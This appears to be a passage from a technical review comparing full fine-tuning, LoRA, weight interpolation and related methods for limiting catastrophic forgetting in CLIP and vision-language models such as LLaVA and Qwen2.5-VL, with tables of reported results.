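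In larger models, the relationship between divergence and forgetting is less regular. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models were fine-tuned on mathematics with many different settings, and those that moved further from their starting point scored lower on both helpfulness and safety. But *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and some of its results go the other way. After training on general-knowledge questions with answers from a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 48 and lost 28.9 points on other tasks. When trained instead on answers it had generated itself beforehand, it had a divergence of only 39 but lost 34.6 points.

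*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of how far a model's outputs had moved. In a small experiment, two fine-tuned models had almost identical scores, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

One likely reason is that all these measurements use inputs from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on the old task's inputs limits how much performance on that task can fall. Divergence on the new task's inputs provides no such limit, since a CLIP model could change its outputs only slightly on satellite photographs and a great deal on flowers. Measuring divergence on old inputs requires some old data or a substitute, such as Peng and colleagues' reference images.

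### Learning jigsaw puzzles with different training data

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested these ideas on a vision-language model. They cut photographs into nine shuffled pieces and trained Qwen2.5-VL to put them in order, a task at which it had scored zero. They then tested its older abilities: finding the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO), reading documents (DocVQA) and answering general visual questions (MMStar). These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter version:

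| Training | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0 | 94.4 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 89.4 | 94.4 | 64.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 80% | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, with GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 92.1 | 59.1 |
| Supervised, with the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning | 81% | 81.4 | 93.5 | 60.4 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the most, but it used a KL divergence penalty and a learning rate ten times lower than supervised training. It also needed 27,360 steps, compared with 400 for supervised training on answers alone. Because of these differences, the result can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

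The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they share an algorithm and hyperparameters and differ only in the training text. Training on the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning did much less damage than training on GPT-4o's. The reinforcement-trained model's reasoning was also more predictable to the original Qwen model, even though the puzzle task was new.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small steps. At learning rate η, training on an example u changes the log-probability of another example w by about

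η ∇log p(u) · ∇log p(w)

Swapping u and w gives the same number, so if learning w during pretraining made u more likely, then training on u should also make w more likely. Training on text that the original model already predicts fairly well is therefore less likely to interfere with what it learned. This assumes that the interactions between examples have stayed roughly the same since pretraining.

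Some of the measured forgetting was a change in answer format. After training on puzzle answers alone, the model often replied to RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers, as if solving a puzzle, instead of the labelled box the test required. Its score of zero on MMStar probably has a similar cause, since MMStar is multiple-choice and random guessing would get some answers right.

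## Full fine-tuning and adapters compared on CLIP

The comparisons of full fine-tuning and LoRA described so far used language models. For CLIP, the most detailed comparisons come from a single author, Ruize Xia. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, from April 2026, compares the two methods at equal learning rates. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, from November, uses the best learning rate for each. LoRA preserved far more zero-shot accuracy in both papers. Experiments by other groups suggest that the size of this advantage depends heavily on the target task, and that a simple correction after training can bring full fine-tuning close to LoRA.

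### Equal learning rates

In April, Xia fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder on EuroSAT's satellite photographs and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. The two methods shared four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and each setting ran with five random seeds, which makes 80 runs. Training lasted 20 passes over EuroSAT or 30 over Pets, and the adapters had rank 8. Xia then tested zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained model scored 60.22%. These are averages over all four learning rates:

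| Target task | Method | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets | Full | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% |

The same learning rate usually trains an adapter more gently than a full model, so using equal rates does not make the comparison fair. At the lowest rate, LoRA reached only 19.13% on Pets, so it had hardly learned the task and had little chance to forget anything. Those runs lower LoRA's average on Pets and raise its average on CIFAR-100.

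Comparing each method at its best learning rate for Pets avoids this. LoRA did best at 0.00005, with 91.91% on Pets and 51.91% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning did best at 0.00001, with 91.20% on Pets and 5.01% on CIFAR-100. LoRA scored slightly higher on Pets and about ten times as high on CIFAR-100, even though its learning rate was five times as high.

Lowering the adapter rank didn't clearly preserve more of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100. In single runs of fine-tuning on EuroSAT, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 40.51% with rank 4, 47.28% with rank 8 and 39.35% with rank 16, compared with 9.43% after full fine-tuning.

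Xia's April study has only one usable test of forgetting. It also reports zero-shot scores on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, but the pretrained model scored 0.20%, which is worse than random guessing. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.18% on Flowers102 for a CLIP model of the same size. Xia's evaluation probably paired the flower categories with the wrong captions.

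### Rates chosen by validation accuracy

The November study tested learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001 and used the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation images. Training was much shorter, at six passes over 1,600 EuroSAT images or 1,480 Pets images, or about 300 steps. After settling on the analysis, Xia checked the conclusions on two more target tasks, DTD (47 categories of texture) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign).

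The last three columns give zero-shot retention. Food-101 consists of photographs of dishes, and ImageNet-R of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet categories.

| Target task | Method | Learning rate | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full | 0.00001 | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 0.0001 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
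| Pets | Full | 0.00003 | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 0.0001 | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| DTD | Full | 0.00001 | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| DTD | LoRA | 0.0001 | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB | Full | 0.00003 | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| GTSRB | LoRA | 0.0001 | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from Pets, where it was more accurate than full fine-tuning and did almost no damage to the model's other abilities. On DTD, the two methods learned the task about equally well. On GTSRB, LoRA was 14 points less accurate, so it may have done less damage there partly because it learned less.

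On all four tasks, the learning rate chosen for LoRA was the highest one tested, which suggests that the range didn't go high enough. At a higher rate, LoRA might have learned more and forgotten more. On EuroSAT, its retention was already falling as the rate rose. The table may therefore overstate LoRA's retention somewhat, especially on GTSRB, but this can't explain the Pets result.

The amount of forgetting also depends on the test. On every task, full fine-tuning lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, Xia's main measure, than on the other two tests. After training on EuroSAT, for example, the fully fine-tuned model kept 41.2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 but 83.6% on Food-101. LoRA kept more accuracy on all three tests. The order of the methods stayed the same with adapters of rank 4 or 16 and with seven caption templates instead of one.

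### Whether a smaller step closes the gap

In some language models, full fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserved as much as LoRA or more. When CLIP was trained on EuroSAT, lowering the rate helped a great deal, but full fine-tuning still preserved less than LoRA. With full fine-tuning, CLIP kept 3.7% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the highest rate in the November study and 55.0% at the lowest. With LoRA, it kept 86.4% at a rate 33 times higher than the lowest full fine-tuning rate. An even lower rate would preserve more, since a rate of zero preserves everything, but at some point the model would no longer learn the task in 300 steps.

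Training for longer at a low rate doesn't seem to solve the problem either. At a rate of 0.00001, one 20-pass run in April kept 21% of the model's original CIFAR-100 accuracy, about half as much as the six-pass runs in November. April's lower rates probably did little better. Full fine-tuning averaged 11.28% on CIFAR-100 over the four rates, and single runs at the two higher rates scored 12.71% and 2.07%, so the two lower rates must have averaged roughly 15%, or 25% retention. A single run at the lowest rate still reached 98.85% on EuroSAT.

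The new classifier may partly explain why small steps fail to prevent forgetting. Xia trained it along with the encoder, and Kumar and colleagues proved for a simple model that small steps don't prevent the distortion a badly initialised classifier causes. However, Xia's LoRA runs also trained a new classifier, so this wouldn't explain why LoRA forgets less. Training the classifier first and then comparing the two methods would help separate these effects.

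### Weight interpolation and partial training

Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, Xia tried three other ways to trade off adapting the model against preserving what it learned in pretraining: training only the classifier (a linear probe), training only the last of the encoder's 12 blocks, and interpolating the weights of a fully fine-tuned encoder with those of the original.

| Method on EuroSAT | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 retention |
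|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.1% | 100% |
| Last block only, rate 0.00001 | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Full, halfway interpolation | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, rate 0.0001 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full, rate 0.00001 | 97.2% | 41.2% |

Weight interpolation takes place after training. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − β)θ₀ + βθ₁

Setting β to 0.5 moves every weight halfway back to its pretrained value. When Xia retrained the fully fine-tuned model with three seeds, moving the weights back this way raised its average retention from 43.9% to 90.8%.

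A rough calculation shows why interpolation can recover much of the old performance while giving up little of the new. Suppose the loss on old tasks is lowest at θ₀ and rises with the square of the distance from it. Halfway to θ₁, it has risen by only a quarter of the full amount. If the loss on the new task has the same shape around θ₁, the halfway model also keeps three-quarters of the improvement on that task. In Xia's runs, interpolation reduced the lost retention from 56.1 points to 9.2, about a sixth of its original size.

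The interpolated model lies close to LoRA on the frontier, with slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher retention. Interpolation halves the weight change from full fine-tuning without changing its rank, so low rank is not necessary for a good balance. A complete comparison would also interpolate the LoRA model, by halving BA, but Xia reports interpolation only for full fine-tuning.

It also matters which weights change. Training only the last block at a learning rate of 0.0001 moved the encoder's weights further than full fine-tuning at 0.00003, but it kept 83.8% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, while full fine-tuning kept 22.3%.

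Interpolation can lose more of the gain from fine-tuning on other tasks. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, fully fine-tuned the image encoder of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find photographs of the same product. This raised the retrieval score from 45.9 to 76.9, but interpolating halfway lowered it to 65.4, losing more than a third of the gain. Interpolation did restore most of the model's ability to match images with text. The share of searches between photographs and captions whose top result was correct had fallen from about 68% to 55.7%, and it recovered to 66.8%.

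### Predicting forgetting from unlabelled images

Measuring retention requires labelled images from other tasks, which a developer in a specialised field may not have. In November, Xia tested whether measurements on a few hundred unlabelled images from the target task could be used instead. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with retention on CIFAR-100. A value of 1 means the measure puts the runs in the same order as retention, and −1 means the reverse order.

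| Measure of change from the pretrained model | EuroSAT and Pets | DTD and GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Attention entropy, size of the change only | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Attention entropy, with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA measured after the first of the six passes predicted retention just as well, because the order of the runs hardly changed after that. In the median run, 40% of the total weight change happened in the first pass, when the learning rate was near its peak. An early measurement might be less informative if training started more slowly.

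CKA's lead over embedding drift and weight change is uncertain because the 48 runs on EuroSAT and Pets come from only 16 different settings. CKA also does less well at choosing between good models. Among EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the run with the highest CKA kept 50.1%, the one with the least embedding drift kept 56.9%, and the one with the smallest change in attention entropy kept 24.0%. A random choice would have kept 41.2% on average.

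The November results also show that broad attention is an unreliable sign of a well-preserved model, which corrects the interpretation in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*. In April, runs whose attention stayed broader had higher CIFAR-100 accuracy, with correlations of 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets, and Xia took broad attention as a sign, though not a cause, of preservation. However, the direction in which attention changes depends on the task. On DTD, full fine-tuning broadened attention about twice as much as LoRA did but preserved far less. On EuroSAT, the chosen full and LoRA models had almost identical entropy changes, +0.99% and +0.98%, but retention was 41.2% for full fine-tuning and 86.4% for LoRA.

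Xia traced the direction of the change to the last six blocks of the encoder, and suggested that attention broadens on land use because the evidence is spread over the whole image, and narrows on pets because a pet occupies one part of it. Xia used this explanation to predict the results on the two added tasks before training on them, and the predictions held up well. Attention in the late blocks broadened in seven of eight settings on DTD's textures and in none of eight on GTSRB's traffic signs. A developer who knows which direction to expect can still use attention entropy to see how strongly a particular setting is changing the model.

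The same CKA score can mean different things in different studies. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of only 0.40 after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. It also quotes an earlier paper in which this kind of training lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 68.2% to 63.6%, a retention of 93%. Xia's fully fine-tuned Pets models had a higher CKA, 0.68, but a retention of only 22%. Morelli and colleagues compared features at the encoder's output, while Xia averaged over all 12 blocks, so the two CKA scores aren't directly comparable.

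A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its CKA score stays high. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports that training LLaVA on text to unlearn harmful behaviour cut the success rate of harmful visual prompts from 86% to 1%, although CKA for the visual inputs stayed at 0.95.

Experiments that limit feature changes during fine-tuning suggest that these changes cause forgetting, which Xia's correlations alone can't show. Morelli and colleagues added a penalty on the squared change in each image's features during full fine-tuning. CKA stayed at 1.00, and average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 64.5%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary full fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose, from 81.3% to 82.8%.

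Ypsilantis and colleagues directly compared penalties on feature changes and on weight changes. Ordinary full fine-tuning on products lowered the image-text retrieval score by 12.8 points. A penalty on weight changes reduced that drop to 7.6 points. A penalty on feature changes, measured on ImageNet photographs, reduced it to 1.8 points, and performance on products was just one point lower. How the weights change therefore seems to matter mainly through its effect on the features.

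### ImageNet reverses the order

Chopra and colleagues ran the independent comparison closest to Xia's and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned the same size of CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet. The last column shows the average of results on altered versions of ImageNet and on eight unrelated datasets.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3% | 57.4% |
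| Full | 74.9% | 56.6% |
| LoRA | 72.8% | 55.0% |
| Full, interpolated | 70.2% | 58.1% |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also lost more accuracy on the eight unrelated datasets. Both losses were small. Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on these datasets only from 59.3% to 57.2%, whereas Xia's fully fine-tuned models often lost most of their accuracy.

Two differences could explain this. ImageNet's photographs cover 1,000 varied categories, so fine-tuning on them uses many of the features that other tasks need, while satellite photographs or traffic signs use far fewer. Chopra and colleagues also built the classifier from caption embeddings, so it was useful from the start and the encoder needed less adjustment. Neither explanation has been tested directly. LoRA might have done better with another learning rate, since the baselines shared one training schedule.

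Chopra and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 between how far the weights moved and zero-shot accuracy. This correlation is a poor guide for ordinary fine-tuning, because the kind of training made much more difference than the distance in their results. Full fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size and lost 2.1 points on the unrelated datasets. Three methods that train on deliberately distorted images moved the weights only slightly further, by 41% to 47%, but lost between 14 and 21 points.

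### Many tasks and larger models

*A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) covers far more data than Xia's studies. It used 41 datasets to update a CLIP ViT-B/16 model in 20 stages and tested forgetting on 22 others. It also removed several differences between pretraining and fine-tuning by training both encoders with the contrastive loss and drawing about a third of the examples in each stage from data like that used in pretraining. Each method had the same computing budget and its own tuned learning rate.

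Full fine-tuning learned the most and retained the least, and LoRA fell between it and methods that change only a few selected weights. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 64 increased both learning and forgetting, but the extra learning did not make up for the loss. LoRA seems to have traded learning for retention here, whereas Xia found that on Pets it reduced forgetting with almost no loss of learning.

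Averaging weights gave a better balance than either method. After each stage, the researchers averaged the newly trained weights with the previous ones, giving the previous ones 85% to 95% of the weighting. The model learned a great deal, though less than with plain full fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the 22 other datasets rose slightly above the pretrained level.

Larger models also learned more and retained more, so results from Xia's small encoders may exaggerate the damage in larger ones. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) is consistent with this. Fully fine-tuning the larger ViT-L/14 model on detailed captions lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%, while the average score for matching images with captions rose from 63.3 to 76.7. The captions may explain much of this result, since training on them keeps teaching the model to match images with text, an ability that training on class labels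 does not protect.

### Image features can outlast their match with text

Freezing the text encoder, as Xia did, prevents the caption embeddings from adjusting when fine-tuning changes the image embeddings. Ypsilantis and colleagues also froze it when they fine-tuned SigLIP and another image-text model, TIPS, to recognise plant and animal species. They tested separately how well the fine-tuned image embeddings matched other images and how well they matched text. The image score measures how highly the model ranks pictures of the same category, and the text score is the percentage of searches with a correct first result.

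| Model | Image search on other tasks, before and after | Image-text search, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 51.5 → 49.9 | 68.3% → 51.9% |
| TIPS | 49.1 → 44.3 | 64.2% → 28.6% |

The two scores are on different scales, but the contrast is large, especially for TIPS. The models could still tell unfamiliar images apart, but their image embeddings no longer lay near those of the right captions. Rotating the image embeddings would cause this kind of damage. Ypsilantis and colleagues did not train adapters, so we don't know whether LoRA protects the image features and their match with text equally well.

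Low-rank adapters can still make large changes to how a model matches images with text. *HALoRA* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started from an image encoder and a text encoder that had never been trained together, and used CLIP's contrastive loss to match them. Given a photograph, the fully fine-tuned model ranked a correct caption first 56.1% of the time. The LoRA model, with 2.56% as many trained parameters, did so 54.7% of the time. If adapters can build such a match almost as well as full fine-tuning, they could presumably also destroy one.

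## Full fine-tuning and adapters compared on language models that read images

After fine-tuning, a vision-language model may still recognise what is in a picture but stop answering the question about it. CLIP can't fail this way because it doesn't answer in words. This failure accounts for much of the forgetting in studies of vision-language models, and neither LoRA nor a small learning rate fully prevents it. On other tests, full fine-tuning with a small enough learning rate preserved about as much of what the model had learned as LoRA did.

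### LLaVA trained as an image classifier

In an early study, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA as an image classifier. They gave it a list of categories and asked it to name the object or digit in a picture, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answer matched the label. Before any further training, LLaVA-7B scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10, while a CLIP model with the same kind of image encoder scored 95.4%.

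Zhai and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on one dataset at a time, always with the vision encoder frozen. Some runs trained only the projector, while others trained the projector in full and the language model with LoRA. They lacked the resources to fine-tune the whole language model, so their study doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

These results come from training LLaVA-7B on CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and miniImagenet is a small version of ImageNet with 100 categories.

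| Training on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 34.5% | 14.1% | 57.0% |
| Projector, 1 pass | 90.5% | 47.3% | 34.9% | 20.5% |
| Projector, 3 passes | 92.2% | 36.2% | 30.8% | 17.1% |
| Projector and LoRA, 1 pass | 89.9% | 0.4% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Projector and LoRA, 3 passes | 94.6% | 3.1% | 17.9% | 2.8% |

One pass of projector training improved accuracy on the other two sets of photographs, but further passes reversed part of that gain. Training LoRA adapters as well caused severe forgetting, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 and MNIST falling almost to zero within one pass.

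The wrong answers were mostly labels from the training set. After three passes over CIFAR-10 with LoRA, the model called 95% of miniImagenet's French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of its aircraft carriers "ship". It could still match a picture to a similar category, but it chose from CIFAR-10's ten. A model trained on MNIST answered "The airplane is 8" when shown an aeroplane.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a more lenient scoring method, which uses CLIP's text encoder to find the category closest to the model's answer and so gives credit for "The airplane is 8". The LoRA model trained on MNIST scored 7.0% on CIFAR-10 when GPT-3.5 judged its answers and 62.0% with the lenient method. The original LLaVA scored 68.1% with the lenient method, so most of the apparent loss came from how the fine-tuned model phrased its answers. The LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 6.1% on CIFAR-100, even with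 the lenient method.

The lenient scores also cast doubt on the early improvement, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to a better match between visual and text features. With lenient scoring, one pass of projector training on CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 (44.9% to 45.4%) and slightly lowered it on miniImagenet (28.4% to 27.1%). In that run, the model may mainly have learned to answer with a single label.

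### Familiar and new images, familiar and new questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, set out to separate forgetting about images from forgetting how to answer questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ImageNet photographs, always asking it to pick the class of the image from four options. They used CLIP to help choose wrong options that were easy to confuse with the right one. They then tested the model on every combination of familiar and new images and questions.

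| | Familiar kinds of image | New kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | ImageNet and a newer version of it | Flowers, cars and other objects |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA: facts about the object in an ImageNet photograph | MMMU and VMCBench: general tests of visual understanding |

In this study, full fine-tuning means training every weight of the language model while keeping the vision encoder and projector frozen. The LoRA run froze the same parts and put rank-8 adapters on the language model. It used batches twice as large for half as many steps, so both runs used the same number of examples.

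The paper gives two conflicting results for full fine-tuning at the lower rate on familiar images with new questions. Its main results table lists a gain of 1.06 points, while the text describes a fall from 53.35% to 42.95%. The fall is probably right, because a later experiment starts from the same 42.95%. The table's column is probably mislabelled, because the gain nearly matches the change the paper reports elsewhere for the familiar question on new images, from 86.80% to 87.87%. In the table below, the fourth column follows that reading, and the last two columns show changes in percentage points from the pretrained model.

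| Part trained | Method and learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Familiar question, new images | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Full, 0.00001 | 91.56% | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model | LoRA, 0.0001 | 91.08% | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Language model | Full, 0.000001 | 91.37% | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 0.00001 | 91.08% | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 0.000001 | 90.96% | −1.36 | +0.49 |
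| Projector | Full, 0.00001 | 89.68% | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Projector | Full, 0.000001 | 86.86% | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The pretrained model scored 80.11% on ImageNet, so all these runs learned something, and the three language-model runs learned about equally well. LoRA looks far safer in the first two rows, where the learning rates differ by the usual factor of ten. Full fine-tuning cut accuracy on new questions about new images from 61.8% to 28.2%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

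Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning by another factor of ten removed nearly all this damage and lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. This run did slightly better than LoRA in all three columns. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, so LoRA might have done as well or better at a lower rate. Still, the comparison shows that full fine-tuning can learn this task without the severe losses seen at the higher rate.

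Which part of the model is trained also matters. At a learning rate of 0.00001, training the vision encoder harmed the model's ability to recognize new kinds of object more than its ability to answer new questions. Training the language model did the most harm to answering new questions. Training only the projector was safe, but the model learned less.

### Does a small learning rate always work?

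When Xia trained CLIP on satellite photographs, full fine-tuning preserved less than LoRA even at the lowest learning rate. One possible explanation for the different result here is that Qwen2.5-VL had no new, randomly initialized classifier to adjust to. Another is that ImageNet is a varied dataset, and training on it did little damage to CLIP either.

Varied data can't be the whole explanation, because the low rate also worked on narrow datasets. Li and colleagues trained the same model to identify white blood cells under a microscope, which raised its accuracy from 18.2% to 84.3%. Its general score, measured on new questions about new images, fell only from 61.8% to 61.2%. When they trained it to recognise surgical instruments, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.3% and the general score was 61.6%. For these tasks they report only full fine-tuning at the low rate, so the model might have learned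 more at a higher rate, and it's unclear how LoRA would have compared.

Other models gave broadly similar results. At the low rate, ImageNet training left the general score of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 41.5% to 37.7%. LLaVA also learned much more, as its ImageNet accuracy rose from 65.5% to 91.4%.

With a low learning rate, a model could also learn too slowly when there is little data, but this was a minor problem in Li and colleagues' tests. With 2.5% of the ImageNet examples, the model reached 87.0% at the low rate and 87.5% at the high one. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* describes a sharper trade-off in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where higher rates improved accuracy on the target dataset but caused severe forgetting on others.

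Many comparisons don't include a gentle version of full fine-tuning. For example, *Model-Dowser* (2026) proposes a way to limit forgetting in LLaVA and a similar model, NVILA. All its experiments use a learning rate of 0.00002 for five passes through the training data. This learning rate is twice the one that did so much damage in Li and colleagues' study, although the models and tasks differ.

An adapter can also have the opposite problem and hardly learn. *CFA* (2026) trained a model on MedBookVQA, a set of medical questions about images. Supervised fine-tuning without adapters reached 95.1% on this task, but the model's score on the worst-affected other test fell by 78.8%. LoRA reached only about 51%, and its scores on the other tests rose by 2.7% on average. The paper attributes LoRA's limited forgetting to how little it had learned.

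*CFA* also added a loss that keeps the model's outputs on reference inputs close to those of a frozen copy. With this loss, supervised fine-tuning still reached 92.5% on the medical task, and the largest drop in old abilities shrank to 9.1%. In this setting, the model could therefore preserve old abilities without its accuracy on the medical task being as low as LoRA's.

### When the model ignores the question

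Li and colleagues report that a low learning rate was not enough to prevent a loss of accuracy on the remaining combination, familiar images with new questions. For example, ImageWikiQA might pair a photograph of an animal with a question about its habitat. Accuracy fell by 10.4 points after full fine-tuning at the low rate, and it also fell with LoRA.

They suspected that the model had learned to classify any ImageNet-like photograph, whatever the question. To test this, they replaced one of the wrong options with the name of the object in the picture. For example, if the question asked where the fox in the picture lives, one of the options would now be "fox".

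| Model | Ordinary options | Object's name among the options |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25% | 42.05% |
| After full fine-tuning at 0.000001 | 42.95% | 5.55% |

The pretrained model had some tendency to pick the object's name, but the fine-tuned model picked it so often that it scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model was ignoring the question but still had the knowledge needed to answer it.

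The experiment strongly supports the first half of this conclusion. The second half is less certain, because accuracy also fell by ten points on the ordinary version, where the object's name wasn't one of the options. The model may have picked whichever option was most closely associated with the name, or it may have lost some knowledge as well.

Neither LoRA nor small steps solved this problem, probably because every training example contained the same question, so the model could answer correctly without reading it.

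Li and colleagues therefore replaced half of the ImageNet examples with examples from one of three other datasets and again used full fine-tuning at the low rate. Flowers102, which has the same kind of classification question, helped only slightly. OCR-VQA, which contains questions about text in images, helped more. LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions and questions about images, helped most.

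The difference between Flowers102 and LLaVA-665K suggests that the variety of questions mattered more than the extra images. Taking up to half of the training examples from LLaVA-665K greatly improved accuracy on ImageWikiQA and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about one point. Raising the share to 70% brought no further benefit. The added examples didn't need to show ImageNet photographs, so a developer could probably reuse one general dataset for many target tasks.

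### Five tasks in a row

Fine-tuning a model on several tasks in sequence also tests whether it keeps what it learned during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order. In the LoRA runs, they added each finished adapter to the weights and started a new one for the next task. These are the accuracies after the whole sequence, without reusing any data from earlier tasks:

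| Training | Satellite | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 28.3% | 15.6% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| LoRA, earlier published result | 26.8% | 25.8% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 70.4% |
| LoRA, Li and colleagues | 77.2% | 59.0% | 51.4% | 47.4% | 90.2% |
| Full, Li and colleagues | 79.1% | 61.2% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 91.3% |

Full fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 0.000001, did slightly better than LoRA on all five tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues found a larger advantage for full fine-tuning when they trained RoBERTa on a sequence of tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the advantage almost disappeared when they mixed 20 examples from each earlier task into later training. LoRA then averaged 67.0% accuracy and full fine-tuning 67.2%, though these runs also used a higher LoRA rank, 16 instead of 8.

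The gap between the two LoRA rows is far larger than the gap between the methods. In the earlier result, from the researchers who created the benchmark, LoRA left the model worse than the untrained one on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the difference shows that knowing only that a model was trained with LoRA is little help in predicting how much it will forget.

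LoRA has also performed poorly outside that benchmark. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) used standard LoRA to train a Qwen model on one medical dataset and then on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. Performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%. It fell by more than 20% with MoELoRA, an existing variant, and by 5% with the paper's own method. These results show that LoRA can cause severe forgetting, but the experiment did not test whether full fine-tuning would have done better.

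### Image-text similarity inside the language model

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning has disturbed the match between images and text within the language model. *LLaVAFlow* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in LLaVA-1.5 by comparing the vectors at image positions with those at word positions in every layer, before and after fine-tuning on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

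They also developed a training method, called LLaVAFlow, that tries to preserve the original relations between these vectors. It uses a frozen copy of the pretrained model and works as follows:

1. For each example, take the vectors at all positions before the first layer of the language model and after the last one.
2. Build a table of how strongly each final vector resembles each initial one, with a small trained correction.
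3. Do this in both the frozen copy and the model being trained.
4. Add a loss that rewards agreement between the two models about which examples in the batch have similar tables.

Like CKA, this loss compares relations between examples, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to reproduce the original vectors exactly. With LLaVAFlow, the average similarity between image and word positions stayed close to the pretrained model's in layers 1 to 25 and diverged in later layers. Yuan and colleagues see this as a sign that the model kept its general match between images and text while the last layers adapted to the task.

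The similarity curves are weak evidence for that interpretation, because they come from joint runs of images and text and don't subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs. A model could keep the same average similarity and still match images to the wrong words.

The "logit lens" provides a second kind of evidence. It applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to find the word closest to each. In one example, the vector for a patch of a cat photograph gradually became closest to the word "cat" through the layers of the pretrained model. This still happened after fine-tuning with LLaVAFlow, but not after fine-tuning with LoRASculpt, a method designed to limit forgetting. This directly illustrates a lost match between image patch and word, though only for selected images.

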